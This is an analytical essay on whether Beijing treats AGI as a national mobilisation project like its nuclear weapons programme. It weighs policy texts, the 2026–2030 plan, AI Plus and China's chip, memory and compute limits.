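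In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. He compared the technology to the lead goose in a migrating flock, which makes flying easier for the birds behind it, and urged scientists to explore AI's uncharted frontiers. Johnson calls the speech a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions", while acknowledging that Xi did not use the term AGI. But any government that wanted to lead in AI would encourage frontier research, whether or not it was aiming for human-level AI.

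### Zhu Songchun's proposal

The most direct request for an AGI programme on the weapons model came from Zhu Songchun, a computer vision scientist. In March 2023 he proposed that China give AGI the same standing as Two Bombs, One Satellite. He was speaking as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body that cannot make laws or budgets. Zhu had left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city government and the ministries of science and education backed the institute, and Peking and Tsinghua universities were partners.

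Zhu clearly meant AGI in the strong sense, since his institute aims to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. He also criticises large language models and does not expect them to reach AGI by themselves. If the leadership had accepted his proposal, it would have had to choose between his approach and the one DeepSeek and Moonshot use.

Beijing has never publicly given AGI that rank. Zhu's institute kept its state support, but it is a well-connected research institute with far less power than the Second Ministry, which could take factories and engineers from the rest of the government.

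### The Politburo's phrase of April 2023

A month later, at a meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023, the Politburo used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It told officials to attach importance to developing this kind of AI, build an "innovation ecosystem" for it and guard against the risks. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had not used the term before.

*Tongyong* can mean "general" or "in common use", and it can also describe a part that fits many machines. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues that the Chinese term for AGI describes a system's range of uses, whereas American definitions usually stress human-like intelligence. ChatGPT already fitted the Chinese description in 2023, because the same program could write a poem or correct computer code.

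ChinaTalk's Believer replies that everyone was discussing AGI that spring, so the Politburo must at least have considered human-level machines. The Skeptic has better evidence in a *People's Daily* article published a couple of months later. The Party's newspapers usually explain the leadership's new phrases, and this article did so. It referred to the Politburo meeting, distinguished general-purpose AI from specialised AI, and described general-purpose AI as still at an early stage. The article can't prove what the Politburo members had in mind, but it was the explanation that officials across the country received.

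Those officials seem to have understood the phrase in the modest sense. The industry ministry included it in a funding round alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, when training a frontier model already took tens of thousands. Beijing's city government went further in May 2023 with measures to pool computing power, publish training data and explore "new paths" to general AI, including systems modelled on the brain. But it also wanted applications in medicine, finance and city administration. That December, Anhui province hosted a national competition in general AI applications with more than 300 teams, which was a sensible way to find uses for language models but unlikely to produce a human-level machine.

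The regulator did not hurry either. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, but had to wait months for the Cyberspace Administration to finish its rules on generative AI and approve the product before opening it to the public.

### Xi's instruction of April 2025

DeepSeek's R1 model changed the mood in January 2025. Within weeks its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both the premier, Li Qiang, and Xi. The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years for the whole AI supply chain, a category that includes robotics, drones and new materials. In February Gao Wen, who runs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from "weak" to "strong" AI. Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission, sounded more cautious, saying China would not "blindly follow trends". His caution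 may have been partly for the benefit of the diplomats and investors abroad who were listening.

On 25 April Xi held another Politburo study session on AI, and this time he called for making full use of the new-type whole-nation system (Johnson, 2025, *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*). He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, as well as software and hardware that China could control itself. His call is the strongest piece of evidence that the leadership thinks AI warrants mobilisation.

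But in the sentence about the whole-nation system, the method that built the bomb, Xi also told officials to concentrate on putting AI to use. Johnson translates this instruction as "prioritize innovation", but the Chinese, *tuchu yingyong daoxiang*, means to emphasise practical applications, and the official news report put those words in its headline. The phrase matters more than the argument over *tongyong* because its meaning is not ambiguous.

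The industry ministry met on 3 June to carry out the instruction. Its minister, Li Lecheng, set out work on computing power, industrial data, technical standards, tax incentives, open-source communities and tools to detect deepfakes. Factories were to use large models throughout their production. Johnson concludes that the meeting had written AGI "into the operating system" of industrial strategy. But the ministry's phrase was *tongyong da moxing*, "general large models", which it contrasted with models for particular industries, so *tongyong* is very unlikely to mean "human-level" there. Johnson's two accounts of the meeting also describe nothing like the order of July 1961, in which the Central Committee told named ministries to hand over engineers, factories and hospital beds.

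### AI Plus

Beijing's most visible AI policy is AI Plus, which aims to spread AI through the economy and public services. The phrase appeared in the premier's annual report in 2024, and the State Council issued detailed guidance in August 2025. The guidance covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation, with stages ending in 2027, 2030 and 2035. It aims for more than 90 percent of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2030. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes this as a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy, which would be a much more ambitious target.

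Johnson argues that the guidance made "applied AGI" a benchmark for modernising the country. The passages he quotes from it concern scientific models, "AI-native enterprises", and companies that sell models and agents as services, and none of them contains the Chinese term for AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic had already defined AI Plus as "AI + literally anything but AGI".

The AI Plus policy gives developers paying customers, and with enough customers they can afford to train larger models. It resembles China's support for electric cars, in which the state created demand and let companies compete for it. It has little in common with the bomb programme, because no single event would show the leadership that AI Plus had succeeded.

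### What the five-year plan treats as urgent

The Party's Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 2026 to 2030 plan on 23 October 2025. One paragraph calls for improving the new-type whole-nation system and taking "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields "such as" chips, industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list is the same in two separate translations, CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) and Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. AI is not one of the six fields named, though "such as" means the list need not be complete. AI appears three paragraphs later, under the heading of Digital China.

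China's parliament passed the full plan in March 2026 with the same six fields. In the English version, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the measures are "unconventional" rather than "extraordinary". The plan covers AI models under other headings and uses milder verbs for them.

| Subject | What the plan calls for |
|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, instruments, basic software, materials, biomanufacturing | "Unconventional measures" for decisive breakthroughs |
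| AI chips and the software that runs on them | Development, as frontier research |
| The design of AI models | Faster "exploration and innovation" |
| General AI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) | "Actively exploring pathways" towards it |
| Very large computing clusters | Feasibility studies |
| AI in industry, science, public services and government | Full implementation of AI Plus |

Some news coverage blurred these distinctions. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), for example, describes China as pledging extraordinary measures to become a leader in AI and quantum technology. But the plan puts both in a separate section on "strategic frontiers", which calls for the state to strengthen research and look further ahead.

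The separation is only partial. The sentence on the new-type whole-nation system opens the chapter, so it applies to the frontier section too. AI developers also need products from two of the six urgent fields, chips and basic software. The doctrine has always focused mainly on what China cannot make for itself. China already has several companies that train models close to the frontier, but it can't make chips as good as Nvidia's. A leadership that wanted AGI as soon as possible might therefore draw up much the same list, with the emergency effort going into chips, but so might one that had never considered AGI, because cars, phones and missiles also need chips.

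Costigan calls the short line on general AI as close as the plan gets to mentioning AGI, and notes that the premier's report for 2026, published at the same time, did not mention AGI at all. She infers that the leadership sees it as a longer-term goal, worth including in a five-year plan but not in the work for one year. She leaves out one other passage of this kind, in a list of brain science projects, which calls for building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". That goal is more definite than exploring pathways, but it comes after gene editing and organ manufacturing, and the same item covers the treatment of brain diseases.

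The plan's feasibility studies for very large computing clusters are more interesting, because developers need such clusters to train frontier models, whereas a factory or hospital can use AI that runs in an ordinary data centre. A feasibility study may lead to a project, but it may also be done instead of one. The plan also proposes feasibility studies for a research station on the Moon and for hydropower on the Nu River, both of which have been under discussion for years.

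The plan is more specific about the computing power China already has. It calls for a national network to monitor data centres and send work to those with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, thinks the state can do some good here quickly, because local governments have built many data centres without much regard for demand. She thinks it can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips.

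The plan also gives the company leading a task in a state project more say over the technical approach, its partners and the budget. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, reads this as an admission that too many Chinese discoveries stay in state laboratories. Charles Sun of Yale observes that the state steers AI companies by using subsidies and purchasing rules to make its preferred choices the cheapest, rather than by telling them which models to build. Zhipu, for instance, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public-sector customers had come to expect it.

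Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The leadership cares far more about AI than it did then, but most of the new attention is on using the technology.

### The record since March 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). In the official English text of his speech, he asked "How to get along with thinking machines?", then raised questions about security, ethics and the widening gap between those who have AI and those who don't (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). The first of his four observations was about openness, and he encouraged developers to share their work as open source (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*).

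Open source fits awkwardly with a national race to AGI because anyone abroad can download what Chinese developers publish, whereas the bomb's designers published nothing. But Xi was addressing foreign delegations during a quarrel with Washington over the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference calls the event a crucial chance for Beijing to promote its own model of AI development. The speech is therefore better evidence of how China wants other countries to see it than of what its laboratories will do.

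In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that foreigners could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system. VandeHei takes this as the regime's greatest fear about AI. A government that fears losing control of information has reason both to restrain powerful models and to make sure that the most powerful ones are Chinese.

One of the major national tasks that the science minister announced the same month concerns AI, and it is the nearest thing to a central AI project. The announcement does not specify whether the task is to train a frontier model, design a chip or improve factory software.

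Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said at a press conference that the commission would organise "key projects" for AI Plus, starting with mining, work at heights and disaster response. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), from 1 December, also gives the commission's estimate that AI has reached more than 80 percent of key industries. It does not explain what a company has to do to be counted, so the figure may include companies that use very little AI. More than 30 national pilot bases now test AI in fields such as manufacturing and healthcare.

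There is no known budget for AGI. The state's investment in DeepSeek supports a company whose founder wants AGI, but the investors also had financial reasons to buy into a business that was preparing to go public.

### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

Johnson describes Beijing's strategy as having two pillars that support each other, practical applications and AGI research. Applications bring in money and political support, while frontier research could give China an AGI that it controls. A government can pursue both, much as American companies sell chatbots to pay for AGI research.

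But Johnson's argument depends heavily on translation. He tends to read *tongyong* as AGI wherever it appears in an official text, and when it is absent, as in Xi's speeches of 2018 and April 2025, he finds the ambition implied or "tacit". Read this way, no official wording could count against his theory. He also treats a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but the executive does not speak for the Politburo, and private founders have their own reasons to talk about AGI.

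The five-year plan is a fairer test, because Johnson wrote before Beijing released it. He expected more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The plan's chapters on science and on computing contain no figure for computing power or model capability. The plan also gives biomanufacturing emergency treatment but AGI only "exploration", which would be strange if AGI were a top priority. Johnson's case rests on public documents, which would weaken any reply that the real targets are secret.

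The sceptics include Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he argues that Chinese developers are competing in ways other than racing to reach AGI first. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* makes the same case, as does Chan's written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Some Chinese companies talk about AGI, but policymakers and most of the industry care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and building them into physical products.

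The sceptics' view that Beijing wants to put existing models to work fits the record since 2023 much better than the idea of a national AGI programme. AI Plus has targets, pilot bases and a ministry behind it, while AGI is mentioned only briefly in a plan. But the sceptics have trouble explaining why Xi invoked the whole-nation system for AI. China has spread mobile payments and electric cars through its economy without treating them as successors to its nuclear weapons programme. The very large computing clusters are also hard to explain if the only aim is to use existing models.

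Chan's argument has another difficulty, which he partly acknowledges. He attributes the Chinese approach both to Beijing's priorities and to the industry's constraints, chiefly the shortage of advanced chips. A government would emphasise efficient models and practical uses if it did not care about AGI, but also if it wanted AGI and could not get the chips. Seeing what Beijing did with a plentiful supply of chips would distinguish the two cases, but it has never had one.

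ChinaTalk awarded its debate to the Skeptic, on the grounds that there was no centralised push and no sign of a whole-nation effort. Part of that case no longer holds. The Skeptic pointed out that no leading Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, apart perhaps from DeepSeek, but several are now worth many times that. Xi's instruction of April 2025 also used some of the language that had been missing. ChinaTalk had said it would change its mind if it saw the state or major investors "radically centralizing resources", together with a new tone in public statements. The tone has changed somewhat, but resources such as chips and researchers are still spread among rival companies.

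The sceptics are therefore more accurate about policy so far. They are less convincing when they infer what Beijing wants from what it has done. Xi may well want AGI if it turns out to be possible, but see no need yet to take the work away from companies that are making good progress.

### What a secret programme would look like

China's public documents were a poor guide to its intentions in 1956. The twelve-year science plan described the "peaceful use" of atomic energy, and anyone who read that literally would have concluded that China wanted power stations. The government still hides projects of this kind, as it did with the Shenzhen prototype. So the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no AGI programme exists.

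The companies' actions are more informative. A secret programme on the scale of the bomb project would need tens of thousands of advanced chips and a large share of the people who know how to use them. Most of those people work for six companies that release models every few months. If the state had taken their best teams, releases would probably have slowed and familiar names would have disappeared from technical papers, as Cheng Kaijia's did in the 1960s. Instead, Moonshot released two leading models between July and November 2026, and DeepSeek was raising money from private investors.

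That makes a large secret programme unlikely as of late 2026, at least one that draws on the leading companies. A smaller one could exist in a military institute or a national laboratory, with a few thousand chips and researchers little known abroad. It would have far fewer chips than frontier training needs, but it could grow. The leadership could also have privately told the companies to keep going and promised them help with chips and electricity. Outsiders would find that arrangement the hardest to detect, because the companies would behave much as they do now.

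## Whether AGI is a goal that concentrated resources can reach

Beijing could still order an AGI programme on the model of the bomb, as Zhu Songchun urged in 2023. Zhu argued mainly by analogy. Set out in full, the case for such a programme has five premises:

- AGI is a definite goal, and it is possible to reach it.
- The scarce inputs are ones that the state can concentrate.
- The state can direct companies and researchers without making them less productive.
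- One team with one plan would get further than several competing teams.
- China's leaders want AGI enough to give up other things for it.

The last premise, that China's leaders are determined to build AGI, is easy to doubt because they have so far treated general AI as something to explore. But even determined leaders would achieve little if nobody knew what to build or if the necessary chips did not exist.

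### Knowing when it has worked

Whether the device exploded would show if China's 1964 bomb test had succeeded, but no comparable event would show that AGI had been reached. Defining AGI as the ability to do "nearly all cognitive work" leaves open which work counts, how well the system must do it and at what cost.

Chinese definitions of AGI differ considerably. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said that AGI will perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities, as ChinaTalk reported in early 2025. Applying that threshold would first require a list of those capabilities. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, has in mind machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. A program that did all of a company's office work but could not move physical objects might meet Wu's definition but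 would not meet Zheng's.

Officials could choose a set of tests and count any model that passes them all as AGI. But developers can tune a model to a test, so officials would face the same problem as in the steel campaign, where the people being judged could influence the numbers. Narrower targets, such as a working chip design or a mathematical proof that a computer can check, would be harder to fake, but meeting one would show only that the model could do that one thing.

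The lack of a clear endpoint for AGI affects the supervision of a programme more than the value of its work. A model that falls well short of AGI can already write software and earn subscription revenue, whereas an unfinished atomic bomb is useless. An AGI programme that ended early would therefore still have produced something of value. But it would be much harder to stop than a programme with a clear endpoint, because its managers could always claim that the next model would reach AGI.

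### Proof from abroad

When China started its atomic bomb programme, other countries had already shown that a bomb could be built. A national AGI programme would lack that assurance, because no developer has yet shown a system that most experts accept as AGI.

American progress provides some of that assurance, because each time an American model does something new, Chinese developers learn that it is possible. They have usually matched it within three to ten months. But each advance proves only that one step was possible. In 1955 planners could work backwards from a finished weapon to the mines, plants and laboratories they would need. AGI planners can't tell whether the goal is one year away or twenty, or whether today's methods will reach it.

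China could also wait until an American company has built AGI and then mobilise to copy it. Whether that would be too late depends on how quickly AI improves afterwards. Zilan Qian explains in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the leading American laboratories expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated version of this in 2028. If the gains compound quickly, a country that waits for proof will fall further behind every month. A follower could catch up, much as China did with the bomb, if chip shortages or slow physical experiments limit those gains.

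The possibility of rapid self-improvement is the strongest reason for Beijing to start before AGI is fully proven to be feasible. It is also a reason to doubt that mobilisation would help, because rapid self-improvement would favour whoever already had the most compute.

### Which route to bet on

Chinese scientists and company founders disagree about how to reach AGI, and the routes they favour need different things.

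| Route | Who in China favours or pursues it | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling language models, including coding agents | DeepSeek, Zhipu | Advanced chips |
| World models, which predict how a scene will change | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, ByteDance | Advanced chips and video |
| Embodied AI, which learns through robots | Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab | Robots and records of what they do |
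| Brain-inspired and human-like systems | Zhu Songchun, some projects in the five-year plan | New theory |
| Self-improving systems | Shanghai Innovation Institute, MiniMax (in practice) | Chips for experiments, and feedback from use |

The routes in the table overlap, and in some accounts several of them are stages of a single route. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2025 that the company had bet simultaneously on mathematics and code, natural language, and models that also handle images and sound. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, wants to build a "brain" that understands language and images, then give it hands and feet and let it learn from the results. Zhang Bo, who began research on embodied AI in the 1980s, describes a similar sequence: language models that deal with people, then agents that act in a virtual world, and finally robots in the physical one.

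Zhu doubts that language models can reach AGI by themselves. He also disagrees more fundamentally, because he counts emotions and values as part of intelligence. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks large models will remain the foundation for everything that follows, including robots. Some influential people would rather not pursue AGI at all, including Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, whose chips a national programme would depend on. He thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems and leave the philosophical questions to the Americans.

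Self-improvement is the hardest route for outsiders to see because the Chinese groups pursuing it seldom call it that. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that recorded how AI agents used their tools and fed the records back into training. It also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. Qian sees both as close to what American laboratories mean by recursive self-improvement, although the institute described its work in terms of AI Plus.

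The shortage of chips probably influences these opinions. China is short of the chips it would need if AGI comes mainly from automating software research, but it has more robots and factories than any other country, which would be an advantage if AGI requires them. Chinese scientists therefore have a motive to believe in the embodied route, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make them wrong. American laboratories similarly favour the theory that gives an advantage to whoever has the most chips.

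A commission that had to choose between robots and language models would face a harder decision than the nuclear ministry did in 1960, when it chose uranium over plutonium. The United States had already built bombs from both materials, so the ministry's choice affected only speed and cost. An AGI commission that chose robots might spend five years collecting data on physical tasks while a language model built in California reached AGI without it. If the commission chose language models and Zhu is right that they are not enough, it would build better chatbots but not AGI.

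Spreading the money evenly would also be a poor choice. The five-year plan encourages multimodal, agentic and embodied AI as well as "swarm intelligence" without ranking them, which is reasonable for exploration but leaves a crash programme without a priority. The least risky way to concentrate funding is probably to put most of it into language models and coding agents, with smaller sums for the rest. Good coding agents speed up almost any kind of AI research, so the work would keep some of its value even if another route to AGI proved right.

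### What China has to concentrate

Researchers compare AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of calculations a chip can theoretically do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The measure ignores memory, networking and software, so it tends to overstate how well Chinese chips perform.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
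| Share of the world's AI compute acquired since 2022 | About 10 percent | 72 percent |
| Leading designer's output in 2026 | Huawei: 1.5 million chips, worth 0.88 million H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million |
| Compute at one of the largest data centres | 123,000 H100-equivalents (Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia) | 1,112,000 (Colossus 2, Tennessee) |
| Electric power for its computers | 221 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
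| Estimated cost of building it | $8.4 billion | $35.8 billion |

The shares in the first row come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and include the chips that China makes itself. The data on the two sites come from Epoch AI's directory entries *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026), which rely largely on satellite photographs of cooling equipment. The power figures for American sites are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts, but another Epoch AI page gives Colossus 2 1,246 megawatts.

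China's biggest shortage is in chips, and the American supply includes more than Nvidia's. Shipments of Google's AI chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, add much less to China's total than Huawei does.

Money alone can't remove the limits on Huawei's chip production. The tightest is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In 2024 and 2025 Chinese companies relied partly on a stockpile of more than 10 million foreign stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Huawei chips in this year's estimate, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million are a version with slower memory, designed for one part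 of answering users.

Analysts expect the Chinese memory maker CXMT to more than triple the number of wafers it gives to high-bandwidth memory between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Yet if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory, its AI chip output in 2028 would still be only about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China could supply would raise that to 11 percent. At that point the larger problem would be how weak each chip is, because the lithography machines that could fix this are years away.

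In September, Huawei announced a design for linking up to a million processors and brought forward its next training chip by nine months. It also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

US export decisions may affect China's supply of computing power more in one year than any order from the Central Science and Technology Commission could. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

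The state's position is strongest in electricity. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, and state-owned companies run the grid. It needs this advantage because its chips use more power for the same compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Per unit of compute, the site requires about two and a half times as much electricity and money as Colossus 2. At the same efficiency, a million H100-equivalents would need around 2 gigawatts, less than 0.1 percent of China's generating capacity of more than 3,000 gigawatts.

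The funding gap is wide, though harder to measure. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual survey of AI, put private American investment in AI at 23 times China's. That figure excludes Chinese state funds and cheap credit. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. In early 2025 Alibaba announced a plan to invest $52 billion over three years, the largest investment in AI infrastructure by a private Chinese company at the time.

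The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. In March 2026 the leading American model scored 1,503 on a public ranking based on users' votes, and ByteDance's scored 1,464. Chinese companies have managed this with perhaps a tenth of the world's compute, partly by designing efficient models and partly by following methods that others had already developed. So resources don't translate directly into results. This could mean that Chinese teams would achieve much more with more chips, which would support a national programme, or that chips matter less than the case for concentrating them assumes, which would weaken it.

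### Half of China's chips in one training run

If the state took half of China's AI chips to train one model, the other half would have to serve every chatbot user, factory and hospital in the country.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies rent them and Beijing cannot requisition them. Of the 1.82 million inside China, 0.90 million were made in China (0.70 million by Huawei), 0.46 million were bought legally from foreign companies and 0.45 million were smuggled in. By comparison, Colossus 2 has 1.11 million.

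| | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in China | 1,820,000 | 163 percent |
| Half of them | 910,000 | 82 percent |
| Only the Huawei chips in that half | 350,000 | 32 percent |
| The same chips, allowing for losses in use | 130,000 | 12 percent |

On paper, half of China's chips nearly match the largest American cluster. The figure falls to 32 percent because chips from different makers work badly together. Thousands of chips must constantly exchange results during training, but Chinese makers use different software, communication systems and number formats, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). There is little public evidence that anyone has trained a large model on chips from several Chinese makers.

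Engineers are working on ways to train a model on chips from different makers. *H2* (2025) describes tests with a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips of four types, although one type needed workarounds that significantly reduced its efficiency. *HetCCL* (2026), on communication between chips from different vendors, finds that neither existing approach is efficient for training. A pool of hundreds of thousands of chips would be very different from either experiment, so a cautious commission would use one maker's chips.

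The fall to 12 percent accounts for slower networks, weaker software and breakdowns. By the H100 measure, one of Nvidia's newest chips is worth about 3.3 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, but Cunningham estimates that in actual training it does the work of eight to ten. If the figure is nine, each unit of Huawei's rated performance yields 37 percent as much training work as an American unit. Part of the reason is that even in a carefully tuned run, Huawei's chips used only about 30 percent of their theoretical capacity for useful calculations. Cunningham also assumes that failures, restarts and delays take up a large share of the time.

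The pool still falls short of Colossus 2 under more generous assumptions. If chips from all the makers could work together, and the foreign ones ran as well as they do in America, half of China's chips would do 56 percent as much work as Colossus 2. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, would raise that to about 65 percent.

Adding all the chips Huawei is estimated to produce in 2026, and again taking half, would raise the Huawei-only result from 12 percent to at most 30 percent. But Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will grow to 1.82 million H100-equivalents in early 2027, which would lower that figure to 18 percent. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

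The state might do better to pool Nvidia chips. China has about 0.67 million H100-equivalents of them, not counting the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules. Half of that compute would equal 30 percent of Colossus 2's, before losses. But the chips span several generations, and about two-thirds of the total compute arrived illegally. Owners of smuggled chips would be reluctant to declare them, and Nvidia will not repair them.

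The comparison is also a little unfair to China, because three companies share Colossus 2 and no one has reported using all of it for a single model. The Huawei pool is very large by Chinese standards. It would do about as much work as 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Cunningham says could in theory repeat the main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about five days. In 90 days the pool could do more than 15 times as much training as Kimi K3 probably needed, far more than any Chinese company could do alone.

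The pool would contain about 625,000 chips, and it may not be able to run for 90 days. The largest known training run on Chinese chips, for the delivery company Meituan's LongCat 2.0 model, used just over 50,000. Meituan says the run finished without serious setbacks, and Cunningham finds its account plausible, but the model performs well below the frontier. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and gave up, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

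The chips are also spread across the country. Cottier and Bye (2026) calculate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the Horinger site, one of the biggest in China, holds about 113,000 working Huawei chips. The pool would fill more than five such sites, so the state would have to truck chips across the country or train one model over long-distance cables. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that a new research network joining 40 Chinese cities is 98 percent as efficient as a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and nobody has demonstrated that figure on a frontier training run.

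### Leaving the models to the companies

A more modest plan would have the state mobilise the chips, electricity and data centres and let companies build the models. China already does much of this. The Eastern Data, Western Compute programme moves data centres to western regions with cheap electricity. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects. DeepSeek's site there is meant to reach about a gigawatt. The energy company Envision opened another in August, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. State media present the cluster as proof of China's "institutional strengths", and Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) gives the experts' case at length.

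This arrangement is attractive because the state sticks to what it does well. Power lines and buildings have clear specifications, and the state owns many of the companies that supply them. The state would not have to choose between Zhu's theory and Liang's, because nearly every route to AGI needs compute. If one company's approach failed, another could use the same data centre.

But the state would mostly provide data centres and cheap electricity, which China already has in plenty. Local governments have built too many data centres that sit empty, and these can't train models without chips. To make a real difference, the plan would have to increase the supply of memory and advanced chips, which the state's semiconductor programmes have been slowly working on for years, or decide who gets the few chips available.

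Allocating chips to a national programme would mean taking them from someone else. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, all for answering users. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 320,000 of that model in 2026. Serving one company's customers would therefore take the equivalent of about half a year's supply of Huawei's best chip, and a national training run would compete for the same supply.

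The companies can't easily spare their chips. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. If the government borrows a company's chips and its chatbot slows down, the company loses customers and has less to spend on research. Chipmakers would also lose feedback if the chips went to a secret state cluster, because they would hear about faults from one customer instead of dozens. Nvidia's software became good partly because demanding customers kept finding its faults, and ASML's lithography machines improved in much the same way. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could help Huawei in the same way.

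The objection is strong against pooling half the country's chips but much weaker against a smaller pool. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the Ascend 950 class, available for much of a year, could support a whole development programme on the scale of Kimi K3. That is at most 7 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, although it could be nearly a third of that year's 950DTs. Reserving chips for a long period matters more than having a huge cluster, because the final training run may use a fifth or less of a programme's compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments and to refining the model afterwards.

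The state could also assign chips to the work they do best. Three to five Huawei chips match one of Nvidia's newest when running models for users, but they compare much less well in training, so a giant training run would use them for the work they do worst. To get the most from China's mixed stock, a planner would keep Nvidia chips for training, give most of Huawei's to the companies that serve users, and use smaller brands' chips for experiments. DeepSeek and Moonshot already seem to be doing something like this without being told to. The state could extend it by persuading banks and telephone companies to exchange their Nvidia chips for Huawei ones, which would annoy them but would not interrupt any chatbot service.

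### Whether AGI has to earn its keep

China needed only a few nuclear bombs and did not have to sell them. Whether AGI is similar depends on what the leadership wants it for. A system that designed weapons or broke codes could be worth having even if it ran in only one guarded data centre. Most of the other benefits depend on scale. To raise productivity in factories, hospitals and government offices, China would need to run millions of copies, and each copy needs chips for as long as it runs. A country that trained AGI first but could run only a few copies might gain less than a rival that trained it a year later and had ten times the chips.

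A national programme would not strictly need revenue. The Chinese government spends roughly 1.3 trillion yuan (about $190 billion) a year on science, so the $35.8 billion cost of Colossus 2 would be less than a fifth of one year's budget. At the cost of compute in Horinger, the same capacity would take nearly half the budget. The government could afford that with difficulty, if Huawei could supply the chips.

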